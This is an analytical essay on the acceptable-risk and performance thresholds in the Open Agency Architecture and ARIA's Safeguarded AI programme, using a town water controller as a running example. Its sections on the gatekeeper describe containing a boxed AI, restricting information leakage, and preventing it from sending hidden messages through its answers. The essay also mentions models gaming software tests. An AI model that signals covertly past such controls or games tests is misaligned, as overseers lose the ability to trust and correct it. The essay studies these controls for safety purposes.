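Comparing the 10⁻⁴ limit per run with the rate per millennium requires choosing how long a run lasts. If a run lasts a month, as it does for the town's water controller, the limit allows 0.0012 violations a year, or one in about 830 years. This is close to one per millennium only because the run lasts a month. With daily runs, the limit allows one violation about every 27 years, and with ten-year runs, one every 100,000 years.

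The events also differ, since injuring a single person is enough for a violation, whereas davidad's rate counts catastrophes. If one violation in a thousand were a catastrophe, a controller at its monthly limit would cause a catastrophe every 830,000 years. He doesn't specify in his comment whether the rate covers catastrophes from every source or only those that the AI causes.

His 2022 post sets a different standard, that the system's own catastrophic risks must be no worse than the status quo. If the world without the system has a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next decade, a system with a 9% chance of causing one would meet this standard. A limit of one catastrophe per millennium allows only about 1% per decade.

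### Adding up the risk from many systems

Limiting the risk from each system doesn't limit the total risk across systems. If a hundred towns each run a controller at the monthly limit of 10⁻⁴, they can expect 0.12 violations a year between them, or one about every eight years. To keep the combined rate to one violation per millennium, each town would need a monthly limit of about one in 1.2 million.

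These averages hold whether or not the failures are connected, but the timing can be very different. If every controller fails in the same nationwide storm and at no other time, there might be no violations for centuries and then a hundred floods in one month. That might overwhelm emergency services that could cope with one flooded town every eight years.

Dalrymple's sample specification can also miss harm caused by two systems, because it counts only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. Suppose two controllers release water into the same river, and either release would be enough to flood a village. If either controller had done nothing, the other would still have flooded the village, so neither violates the specification, even with a harm bound of zero.

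Treating both controllers as one system closes this gap, because the village stays dry if both do nothing. The 2024 thesis calls for models that people can combine across fields, which would make such a joint proof easier. In one of its examples, a lockdown in an epidemic model changes electricity demand in a power grid model. But the thesis has no rule for dividing a joint limit among several operators, and each would want the largest share.

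### How existing limits are stated

Existing limits on risk usually specify whose risk they cover and for how long. A LessWrong compilation, *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, includes figures that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses for hazardous air pollutants. They allow a lifetime risk of about one in 10,000 for people living near a plant and one in a million for the general public.

The first figure is the same 10⁻⁴ as in Dalrymple's specification, but it applies to one person over a lifetime instead of to everybody over one run. A controller at its monthly limit would cause 0.084 violations on average in 70 years. If the town has 10,000 residents and each violation harms one of them, a resident's lifetime risk is about eight in a million, which is between the EPA's two figures. If each violation harms a hundred people, the same ε gives a risk of 840 in a million, more than eight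 times the EPA's higher figure.

The compilation also covers IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It sets limits per demand for equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency valve, and per hour for equipment that runs all the time. A water controller runs all the time, and its limit of 10⁻⁴ a month is roughly one in seven million per hour.

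### Where the 5% comes from

The 5% figure depends on a game in an appendix to the 2024 thesis. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each choose between a safe route, where they use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and a mainstream route without that restriction.

A player who wins the race with a mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned scores 1, and the loser scores 0.1. If there is an accident, both players score 0. Dalrymple assumes that the mainstream route ends in an accident half the time and the safe route 0.6% of the time. He also assumes that a safe player has a 5% chance of beating a mainstream one.

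The safe route loses value only until the acute risk period ends. If it earns a fraction α₀ of the unconstrained value for T years and the full value afterwards, its total value is

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ,

where γ = 1/1.0533. This γ makes each year worth about 5% less than the one before, in line with US interest rates when Dalrymple wrote. For the outcome of a successful programme, he uses ten years and an α₀ of 16.9%, which makes α about 0.66. The expected scores are then:

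| | Rival takes the safe route | Rival takes the mainstream route |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream route | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51 comes mostly from multiplying a 95% chance of winning by a 50% chance of avoiding an accident. Each player does better by matching the rival, whether the rival takes the safe route or races. This is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Cooperation is stable only while each player expects the other to cooperate.

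Under Dalrymple's assumptions, cooperation is stable if α is above about 0.505. If the safe route produces 5% of the unconstrained value in the meantime, it can take up to about 14 years. If it took 15 years, it would have to produce nearly 9%, so a programme that only just met both of his conditions would fall slightly short.

A safe route that earned nothing would still pass if it took less than about 13 years, because at this discount rate half of all future value comes after that. Earning 5% gives the players only about one more year.

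The assumed 50% chance of an accident matters far more. Dalrymple chose 50% as the least confident estimate, based on a mathematical argument about what to assume without evidence. Players who put the chance at 20% would need a safe route that took little more than four years, if it earned 5% a year in the meantime.

One reader objected to this "95% safety tax", doubting that anyone would voluntarily settle for 5% of the value. The reader thought the plan would probably need worldwide enforcement against developers who relaxed the constraints. The loss is smaller than the objection suggests, because the 95% applies only until the acute risk period ends. A player who gives up 95% for 14 years loses about half the discounted value of the whole future. But a company has to pay its staff and investors during those years, and it can't do that with value that arrives in year 15.

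The game also supports the reader's point about enforcement, since the only player to take the safe route scores just 0.08. Dalrymple hoped that rivals would check proof certificates from each other's AI systems, which could give them a reason to trust each other. Kolly and Segerie expected the plan to require the major labs to stop building larger models for at least a year. A reviewer of their article doubted that this was politically feasible.

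None of this helps to choose ε. With the same ten-year programme, cooperation would remain stable even if the safe route had a 20% chance of an accident, because the mainstream route is so much worse. That risk is thousands of times higher than the 10⁻⁴ in the sample specification, so a stricter limit has to be justified in some other way.

### Drawing out requirements, bargaining and voting

In the 2022 plan, davidad begins with an agenda-setting system that helps representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. Elicitors then help each stakeholder write requirements. Software records who has reviewed each requirement, who defers to whom, and where people have agreed to disagree.

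After the bargaining solver picks a policy, stakeholders compare it with the status quo trajectory and vote on it. The vote is decided by weighted majority, or by any other rule that a weighted majority prefers.

The plan doesn't assign the choice of ε to any one of these steps, and the outcome depends on which step sets it. ε limits the search only if the elicitors set it before the search begins, in which case nobody can trade it away afterwards. If the solver sets it, the risk of harm becomes part of the bargain, and a group that badly wants a reliable supply can offer concessions in return for a looser limit. If people set it at the final vote, they will already have a finished controller with a proven bound, and they may be tempted to call that bound acceptable.

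The 2024 thesis blurs this further. It says that stakeholders should deliberate about acceptable risks, but also that the process should assure that "benefits exceed risks in expectation", which is a different test. Policy C fails the threshold rule on safety, but it prevents 0.007 more supply failures a month than B and may cause 0.00035 more cases of harm. Under the expectation test, a town that considered harm less than 20 times as bad as a supply failure would prefer C. A later edition by Dalrymple drops the phrase about expected benefits. It describes a plan to fund two to four teams from the social sciences, whose work would include "setting acceptable risk thresholds".

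The 2024 thesis suggests a more practical starting point for the performance threshold than 98%. The approach is to choose applications where people already have a working method and try to improve on its performance and robustness. The town's existing equipment succeeds in 90% of months, so τ could be anything above 0.90. A threshold chosen this way is less likely to require a power-seeking policy.

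Somebody also has to decide who the stakeholders are. Kolly and Segerie ask whether they would be countries, religions, companies or future generations, how to weight them, and how to measure what each gains or loses. In the annex to their article, Dalrymple accepts that the plan needs a substantive answer on who gets the most bargaining power, and suggests citizens' assemblies or elected representatives. The weights have to come from outside the procedure, because both the bargain and the vote depend on them.

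### The random dictator

*A list of core AI safety problems* proposes a Nash bargaining solution among the stakeholders, with a random dictator as the fallback if they reach no deal. Under this fallback, one stakeholder chosen at random decides for everyone. The Nash solution picks the option with the largest product of everyone's gains over the fallback.

Suppose the north side of the town wants a strict limit on flooding and the south side wants a more reliable supply. Each rates its own favourite policy at 1, the other side's favourite at 0.4 and a compromise at 0.8. Letting a randomly drawn dictator choose would give each side an average of 0.7. The compromise gives both sides 0.1 more than that, while either side's favourite would leave the other side below 0.7, so the solver picks the compromise. The answer wouldn't change if the north side doubled all its ratings, so nobody has to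 compare one side's satisfaction with the other's.

A commenter pointed out that a few fanatics could exploit this baseline. Suppose one resident in 10,000 believes everyone else is a heretic and would use a powerful AI to torture them, an outcome the other residents rate at −1,000,000. The lottery is then worth about −100 to each of them, so they would accept any deal worth more than that, even one far worse for them than having no controller. The more capable the AI is at hurting people, the stronger the fanatic's bargaining position.

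davidad's reply was that the dictator, too, can choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. Torturing heretics makes them worse off than they would be in that world, so the dictator can't choose it. In the town, if life without the controller is worth 0.5 to each side, neither side can impose its favourite on the other, and only the compromise is left.

The commenter agreed that this difference was important but argued that it could leave no options to choose from. Suppose two fanatics each find any AI that lets heretics go unpunished intolerable, and their definitions of a heretic together cover everyone. Any improvement to anyone's life then makes things worse in the eyes of at least one of them, so no Pareto improvement exists.

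This requires two people whom nothing could compensate, but a plan covering billions might well include them. Counting only people's own well-being would remove the fanatics' veto, because a neighbour's good fortune doesn't damage their health or income. Dalrymple wanted proposals to be as close as possible to fair improvements both on that measure and in people's own judgement, and the fanatics' objections count under the second condition. The commenter's remedy was to give each person special influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts.

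The same rule is a problem for ordinary risk thresholds, even when no one involved is a fanatic. A resident with a private well gains nothing from the water controller but bears a small share of its flood risk. Any ε above zero leaves that resident worse off, so the controller isn't a Pareto improvement unless the town pays compensation.

Stakeholders may also disagree about the baseline risk of catastrophe without the system. Someone who puts it at 50% would welcome a policy that left a 5% risk, but someone who puts it at 1% would strongly oppose that policy because it would raise the risk. Dalrymple wanted the process to accept different world-models from different stakeholders, so the solver would have to account for both estimates.

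### What the 2026 thesis leaves open

In May 2026, Ammann still listed the choice of acceptable risk levels among the programme's open challenges. Her thesis gives no numbers for these levels. In it, she asks how to make these choices well informed and legitimate in the eyes of the people they affect, and she looks to economics, psychology and the study of voting for methods.

She also wants bargaining methods that work with incomplete information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk. For example, if the north side's rating of 0.8 for the town's compromise could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, the solver can't determine whether the compromise beats the lottery's 0.7. The north side might also understate its rating to get a better offer.

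A proof checker can't test for either of Ammann's conditions for success, which are that the specifications be "defensibly close" to what the affected publics would endorse on reflection and that institutions have the legitimacy to act on them.

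## From the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI

In February 2024, Dalrymple published the first version of his thesis for Safeguarded AI, which turned the OAA into a research programme with a budget and an end date. The division of labour between modelling, proof search and policy training stayed much the same, and the safety threshold was almost unchanged. The performance threshold became a target to beat, because Dalrymple now had to show that people would choose these systems over less safe ones.

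### The gatekeeper's test

Dalrymple calls the safeguard a gatekeeper. It is an AI that works out what another, autonomous AI would do in the real world and keeps it within limits that people have agreed for a particular application. People deploy the autonomous AI only if it passes the p% test that Dalrymple preferred to evaluations and red-teaming. Here p is the OAA's safety threshold with a different letter, and Dalrymple doesn't give it a value.

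Later in 2024, Dalrymple used "gatekeeper" more narrowly. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, he describes several layers of formal verification around a powerful AI. The outermost layer limits how much information can leak into or out of the computer that runs the AI. Inside that, a checker verifies whatever solution the AI proposes. The gatekeeper is part of the solution and is deployed with the policy. Before each action, it does the job of the verifier in the black-box simplex architecture, and a simple backup controller takes over if the action is too risky.

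A limit for a whole month then has to be divided among the steps. If the town's water controller acts once an hour, an ε of 0.0001 a month allows each step a risk of about one in seven million. If it acts once a second, the allowed risk per step falls to about one in 26 billion. The gatekeeper has to prove a bound that tight in real time, and it hands control to the backup whenever it can't.

Handing over to a less reliable backup lowers performance. Policy C, the aggressive pump schedule, keeps the water running in 99.2% of months but fails the safety threshold. Suppose a gatekeeper makes C safe by switching in some months to a backup that is only as reliable as the town's existing equipment, at 90%. If the backup runs in one month out of ten, the combined system succeeds 98.3% of the time and meets both thresholds. If it runs in one month out of five, the system succeeds 97.4% of the time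 and misses the performance threshold. A verifier that raises too many false alarms can therefore make a safe system fail on performance.

Dalrymple agreed with his interviewer that officials could use the proven figures to decide whether a system should run. He had in mind a safety case, a structured argument used in the nuclear and aviation industries. A safety case might conclude that the risk of a fatality is below one per 100,000 years. (The 10⁻⁴ limit in his sample specification, applied monthly, would allow about 120 violations in that time.) He also mentioned a curve that regulators use to set how often an accident may happen, depending on how many people it kills. Such a curve would improve on his sample specification, which ignores the number of victims. He had begun discussing a safety case for Safeguarded AI with the UK's AI Safety Institute but didn't have one yet.

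### From a cap to a performance target

The 2024 thesis omits both the 98% cap and the penalty for departing from the status quo trajectory. Dalrymple doesn't explain either omission. The comparison with a world where the AI does nothing remains only in the definition of harm, so a policy can change the town to any extent if nobody is worse off in a way the specification covers.

He replaced the cap with a goal for the programme's machine-learning work. Researchers would train a controller for a complex system, prove a bound on its risk, and show in simulation that it had "better performance" than uncertified baselines and coped better with adverse events. He was answering critics who thought a provably safe AI could never compete with an ordinary one.

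Which candidates pass depends on the baseline. If the town compares them with C, which has no certificate and succeeds in 99.2% of months, the modest policies B and E fall short, with success rates of 98.5% and 98.1%. Only D, which takes over the regional power supply, does better than C. If the town compares them with its existing equipment instead, B, D and E all pass. Dalrymple uses both kinds of baseline, since his goal for the whole programme is to improve on "existing operations". Existing equipment is a fairly steady baseline, but uncertified AI improves with each new model, so a certified AI measured against it has to improve too.

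Beating a baseline is still only a minimum, and a researcher could stop once the AI reaches it. But the training methods Dalrymple lists don't include a stopping point. One of them, probabilistic shielding, removes every action that the verifier would reject and lets the AI learn from the rest. Unless somebody caps the reward, this is constrained maximization, which picks D in the water example. Dalrymple also wanted the specification language to handle regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best one available. By that measure, B's modest performance counts against it.

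The interview moves further from satisficing. To stop the boxed AI from sending messages through its choice of answer, Dalrymple wanted to give it problems with a single best solution and require a proof that no other solution was as good. A cap works against this by making many answers equally good. If the town asked for the most reliable policy within the safety limit, the single best solution would be D. The town could get E, a unique answer that is also mild, by penalizing departures from the status quo, but Dalrymple left that penalty out of the thesis.

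Dalrymple makes one change that does help modest policies, which is to require high performance only in typical situations while keeping the worst-case test for safety. In the earlier example, adding a severe drought to the credal set left D as the only policy that reached 98%. If the drought counts only in the safety test, B and E pass again.

The thesis also contains traces of a good-enough standard. Dalrymple writes that a system's safety doesn't matter "unless it is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". An acceptable substitute doesn't have to be the best, but customers decide what is acceptable, and the phrase sets no upper limit on performance. He deliberately gives up performance only in the backup controller, in exchange for stronger guarantees.

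### From one world to single domains

The best argument for doing without a cap is that the programme no longer relies on a single AI to protect the world. The OAA had a top-level policy that assigned tasks to narrow AIs. Safeguarded AI keeps only the narrow ones, each built for a single use. In the interview, Dalrymple said that an agent that makes monoclonal antibodies, a class of expensive drugs, "doesn't do anything else". Such an agent would have few opportunities to seize a power station, even if doing so would raise its score.

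Ending the acute risk period became an eventual application of Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple now divided the future into three phases. In the first, which is the present, the main danger is people misusing AI. In the second, AI is too dangerous to release but people can still contain it. In the third, AI is so capable that trying to contain it would be hubris, and only full alignment would help. Safeguarded AI is for the second phase, which he thought might last six or seven years if development continued as usual. During that time, narrow agents could make the world harder to attack, for example by producing software without exploitable bugs or building monitors that detect new pathogens on aircraft.

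The thesis sets conditions for a suitable application. Scientists should already understand the system in principle, and small changes shouldn't make it unpredictable. Lack of trust should be the reason AI isn't used, and there should be an existing method to compare it with. Better control should also be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Dalrymple's examples include electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. These conditions limit which tasks the programme takes on, but not how well an AI may do them.

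Grid balancing, which matches electricity supply to demand from moment to moment, shows what this leaves open. Dalrymple put its cost in Britain at about £3 billion a year, up from perhaps half a billion a decade earlier. (ARIA's launch announcement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), gives £7 billion for 2022/3, so a team would have to agree on which costs to count.) A controller that saves £100 million is useful, and one that saves £200 million is better. If the score is money saved, it always improves when the controller manages another set of batteries or another factory's demand. The town worried that D would take over the power supply, but here people would deliberately hand over part of it, so the specification has to state how much control the AI may have.

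ARIA committed £59 million over four years and divided the programme into three technical areas. It later changed all of them, so "Technical Area 2" now means something different from what it meant in 2024.

| Area in 2024 | Its job | What ARIA did later |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Scaffolding | Build a language and a checker for models, specifications and proofs, with tools for the people who use them | Enlarged it and renamed it Tooling |
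| 2, Machine Learning | Train AI to build models, find proofs and produce verified policies | Cancelled it |
| 3, Applications | Put a gatekeeper system to work in a real industry | Turned it towards cybersecurity and renamed it Technical Area 2 |

The first call for theorists offered £3.5 million. For work on applications, ARIA (2024) planned £5.4 million for ten teams, with proposals due by 2 October 2024. It planned a second phase of £8.4 million about a year later. The largest single award, £18 million, was for machine learning.

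### What Dalrymple expected verification to cost

In the interview, Dalrymple described the main drawback of verified AI as the work it couldn't do. He thought only a minority of economically valuable work can be defined precisely enough, or would be worth defining. Safeguarded AI would never produce a general chatbot or a "drop-in" replacement for an office worker. He gave 15% of the economy as an illustration of what it might cover, close to the 16.9% of unconstrained value he assumed in the thesis.

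For the tasks it could do, he expected the cost to be small or even negative. Companies would train their basic models much as before, but in the later stage of training the models would learn from a formal verifier instead of from another language model judging their answers. He thought this would probably be cheaper and produce a more capable model. AI had improved quickly in mathematics and coding during 2024 because computers can check the answers, and he expected formal models to extend this to fields like mechanical engineering.

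His interviewer called this a dream scenario. Dalrymple replied that it wasn't as good as it sounded, because a method that makes AI more capable also needs careful control. He therefore wanted a new organisation with unusually strong governance to do the machine-learning work. Under the thesis, the organisation must keep most of its algorithms secret, since they would make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents.

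He thought the greatest drawback was for the business model, because a company couldn't serve one product to everybody over the web. It would need new interfaces, new institutions and a separate specification for each use.

Dalrymple compared this with the promises of the leading AI companies, most of which had said they would stop if their models reached certain dangerous capabilities and they had no adequate protection. A gatekeeper would let them keep earning something, so he called it "an economic improvement over what they have claimed that they would do". If a company really stops, a verified AI has to beat only policy A, which does nothing, but if the company releases its model anyway, the verified AI has to beat that model.

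### The pivot of 2025 and 2026

ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months designing the new machine-learning organisation. By 27 June 2025, DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), a page of funding calls, listed a competition to award £18 million to a single team or entity, but ARIA never made the award.

Dalrymple explained why in an interview published on 28 November 2025 in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the skills the £18 million was meant to pay for. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked whether they could stop, and the chief executive agreed.

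ARIA moved almost a third of the programme's budget to tooling. The toolkit would now cover software, hardware and systems of many AI agents as well as the control of physical systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control rely on. He also wanted AI companies to train their models with the toolkit, which ARIA would publish as open source. A model can cheat software tests by writing code that passes only those tests, but a proof has to cover every case.

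Early in 2026, ARIA announced a similar change to the applications area. It cancelled the second funding call for physical systems, let the existing projects finish and turned its attention to cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA explains that it had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI to users than a general chat service, but that progress had since disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI" (AI useful for both good and harm) "might not be made openly available".

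This removed much of the gatekeeper's purpose. The OAA's thresholds determine what may leave the box, and they protect people only if dangerous AI has no other way out. Once companies sell such models openly, a town that wants a water controller can buy one that nobody has tested against either threshold.

Dalrymple also stepped down as programme director after almost three years and became a technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped to shape the programme from the start, replaced him. ARIA's notice of the change is undated, but *Term-limited by design* (2026), which ARIA published on 30 April, describes the handover as recent. The timing was not unusual, since ARIA normally appoints its directors for three years, with a possible two-year extension.

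His forecasts had also become more urgent. According to CW Pakistan, a technology news site, he estimated that by late 2026 AI might be able to automate the equivalent of a full day of research and development, including work that improves AI itself. He called the transition high risk. In 2024 he had described a stable agreement to hold off on full superintelligence for about 12 years.

### The thresholds in the May 2026 thesis

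At the start of her rewritten thesis of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before, and aims to improve society's resilience instead. She uses the word "gatekeeper" only when describing the original plan, but keeps the mechanism in her account of physical systems, which may consist of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller.

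The limit on harm relative to doing nothing also remains, as an example of what a specification might contain, but its role has changed. In 2022, a policy had to meet the safety threshold before anyone could let it out of the box. In 2026, a proven limit on harm makes organisations more willing to adopt an AI system, but those that don't ask for one can adopt the system without it.

Ammann doesn't set a cap or say what level of performance is good enough. She comes closest when she writes that the combined behaviour of the controller, monitor and backup could be certified against "safety, robustness, and performance specifications". To be certifiable, a performance specification would probably have to include a minimum. This is closer to the two-threshold rule than the 2024 deployment test, which covered only harm, but a minimum without a cap would accept both B and D. She also expects users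 to judge the programme's results against existing baselines.

In cybersecurity, her initial focus, the safety threshold changes meaning again. A proof about a program usually establishes that a property holds in every case, so ε is zero within the model. The remaining risk is that an assumption is wrong, for example about how the hardware behaves or what an attacker can do. Applicants for the current funding must state these assumptions, and a separate team attacks each finished system. ARIA justifies the focus on the grounds that defenders must secure every entry point because an attacker needs only one workable chain of flaws. A guarantee that covers every case suits this problem well.

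The specification still needs a performance minimum. A firewall that blocks all traffic never lets an attacker in, just as policy A never harms anybody, so the specification must also require that legitimate messages get through. The kind of danger D poses is small here, because a firewall doesn't plan. The danger lies instead with the AI agents that write the code and the proofs. Ammann doesn't want people to trust these agents blindly, but she accepts that their usefulness depends on how well aligned they are, and she leaves open whether leading models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030".

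Her thesis also covers scientific models of the climate or epidemics, where the aim isn't to certify an autonomous AI. She suggests that the tools might check such a model for consistency instead of correctness. Neither threshold applies, because there is no policy to release.

### What the funded projects have shown

ARIA's pages on the programme do not report any funded project with both a proven limit on harm and a measured level of performance. This is partly because the work was still mostly theory, done by about 57 mathematicians, when Dalrymple gave the 2024 interview.

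ARIA lists 22 theory projects, several of which bear directly on the thresholds. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop the theory behind the OAA's credal sets, leads one on learning theory. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham leads another on supermartingale certificates, which are risk scores that are not expected to rise over time. At Oxford, Alessandro Abate's SAINT project concerns formal certification of AI agents in the world, and the University of Oxford puts its grant at £234,000. ARIA's list describes what the theorists should produce but gives no bounds or performance figures.

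Dalrymple expected the theory of credal sets to be ready within about a year of the interview and a usable implementation two years after that. He considered credal sets important because an AI in the box could exploit any gap between a single assumed probability distribution and reality. In May 2026, Ammann still described the common modelling language as something the programme aimed to deliver. In April 2026, two of the project leaders, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, had published a paper on combining Lyapunov functions, which are mathematical guarantees that a system settles down. The paper bears on the problem of joining proofs about separate parts into a proof about the whole, but its result concerns methods rather than a particular controller.

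The applications teams worked on real industries. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports nine teams, two of them led by Oxford. The project ARIA describes most fully is SAILS, which is led by the start-up HASH and works on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chain processes and identified the most promising uses of Safeguarded AI. They are working with companies to build and test systems. For SAILS, ARIA doesn't report a proven bound, a comparison with existing methods or a controller in use.

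The cybersecurity projects are newer. ARIA has awarded £22 million to eight of them, with targets that range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices, but has not yet published results. A further call opened in September 2026. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, as the precedent. Its formally verified software withstood repeated attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. This evidence concerns software that people specified exactly, rather than a trained policy with an estimated chance of causing harm.

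ARIA originally planned to produce both numbers. The applications teams would write specifications and build measures of performance. According to Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, the specifications would "serve as the benchmark evaluations for our entire research programme". The machine-learning organisation would then train controllers, prove bounds for them and compare them with uncertified ones. ARIA cancelled that organisation's funding and the second round of applications before anyone could make the comparison.
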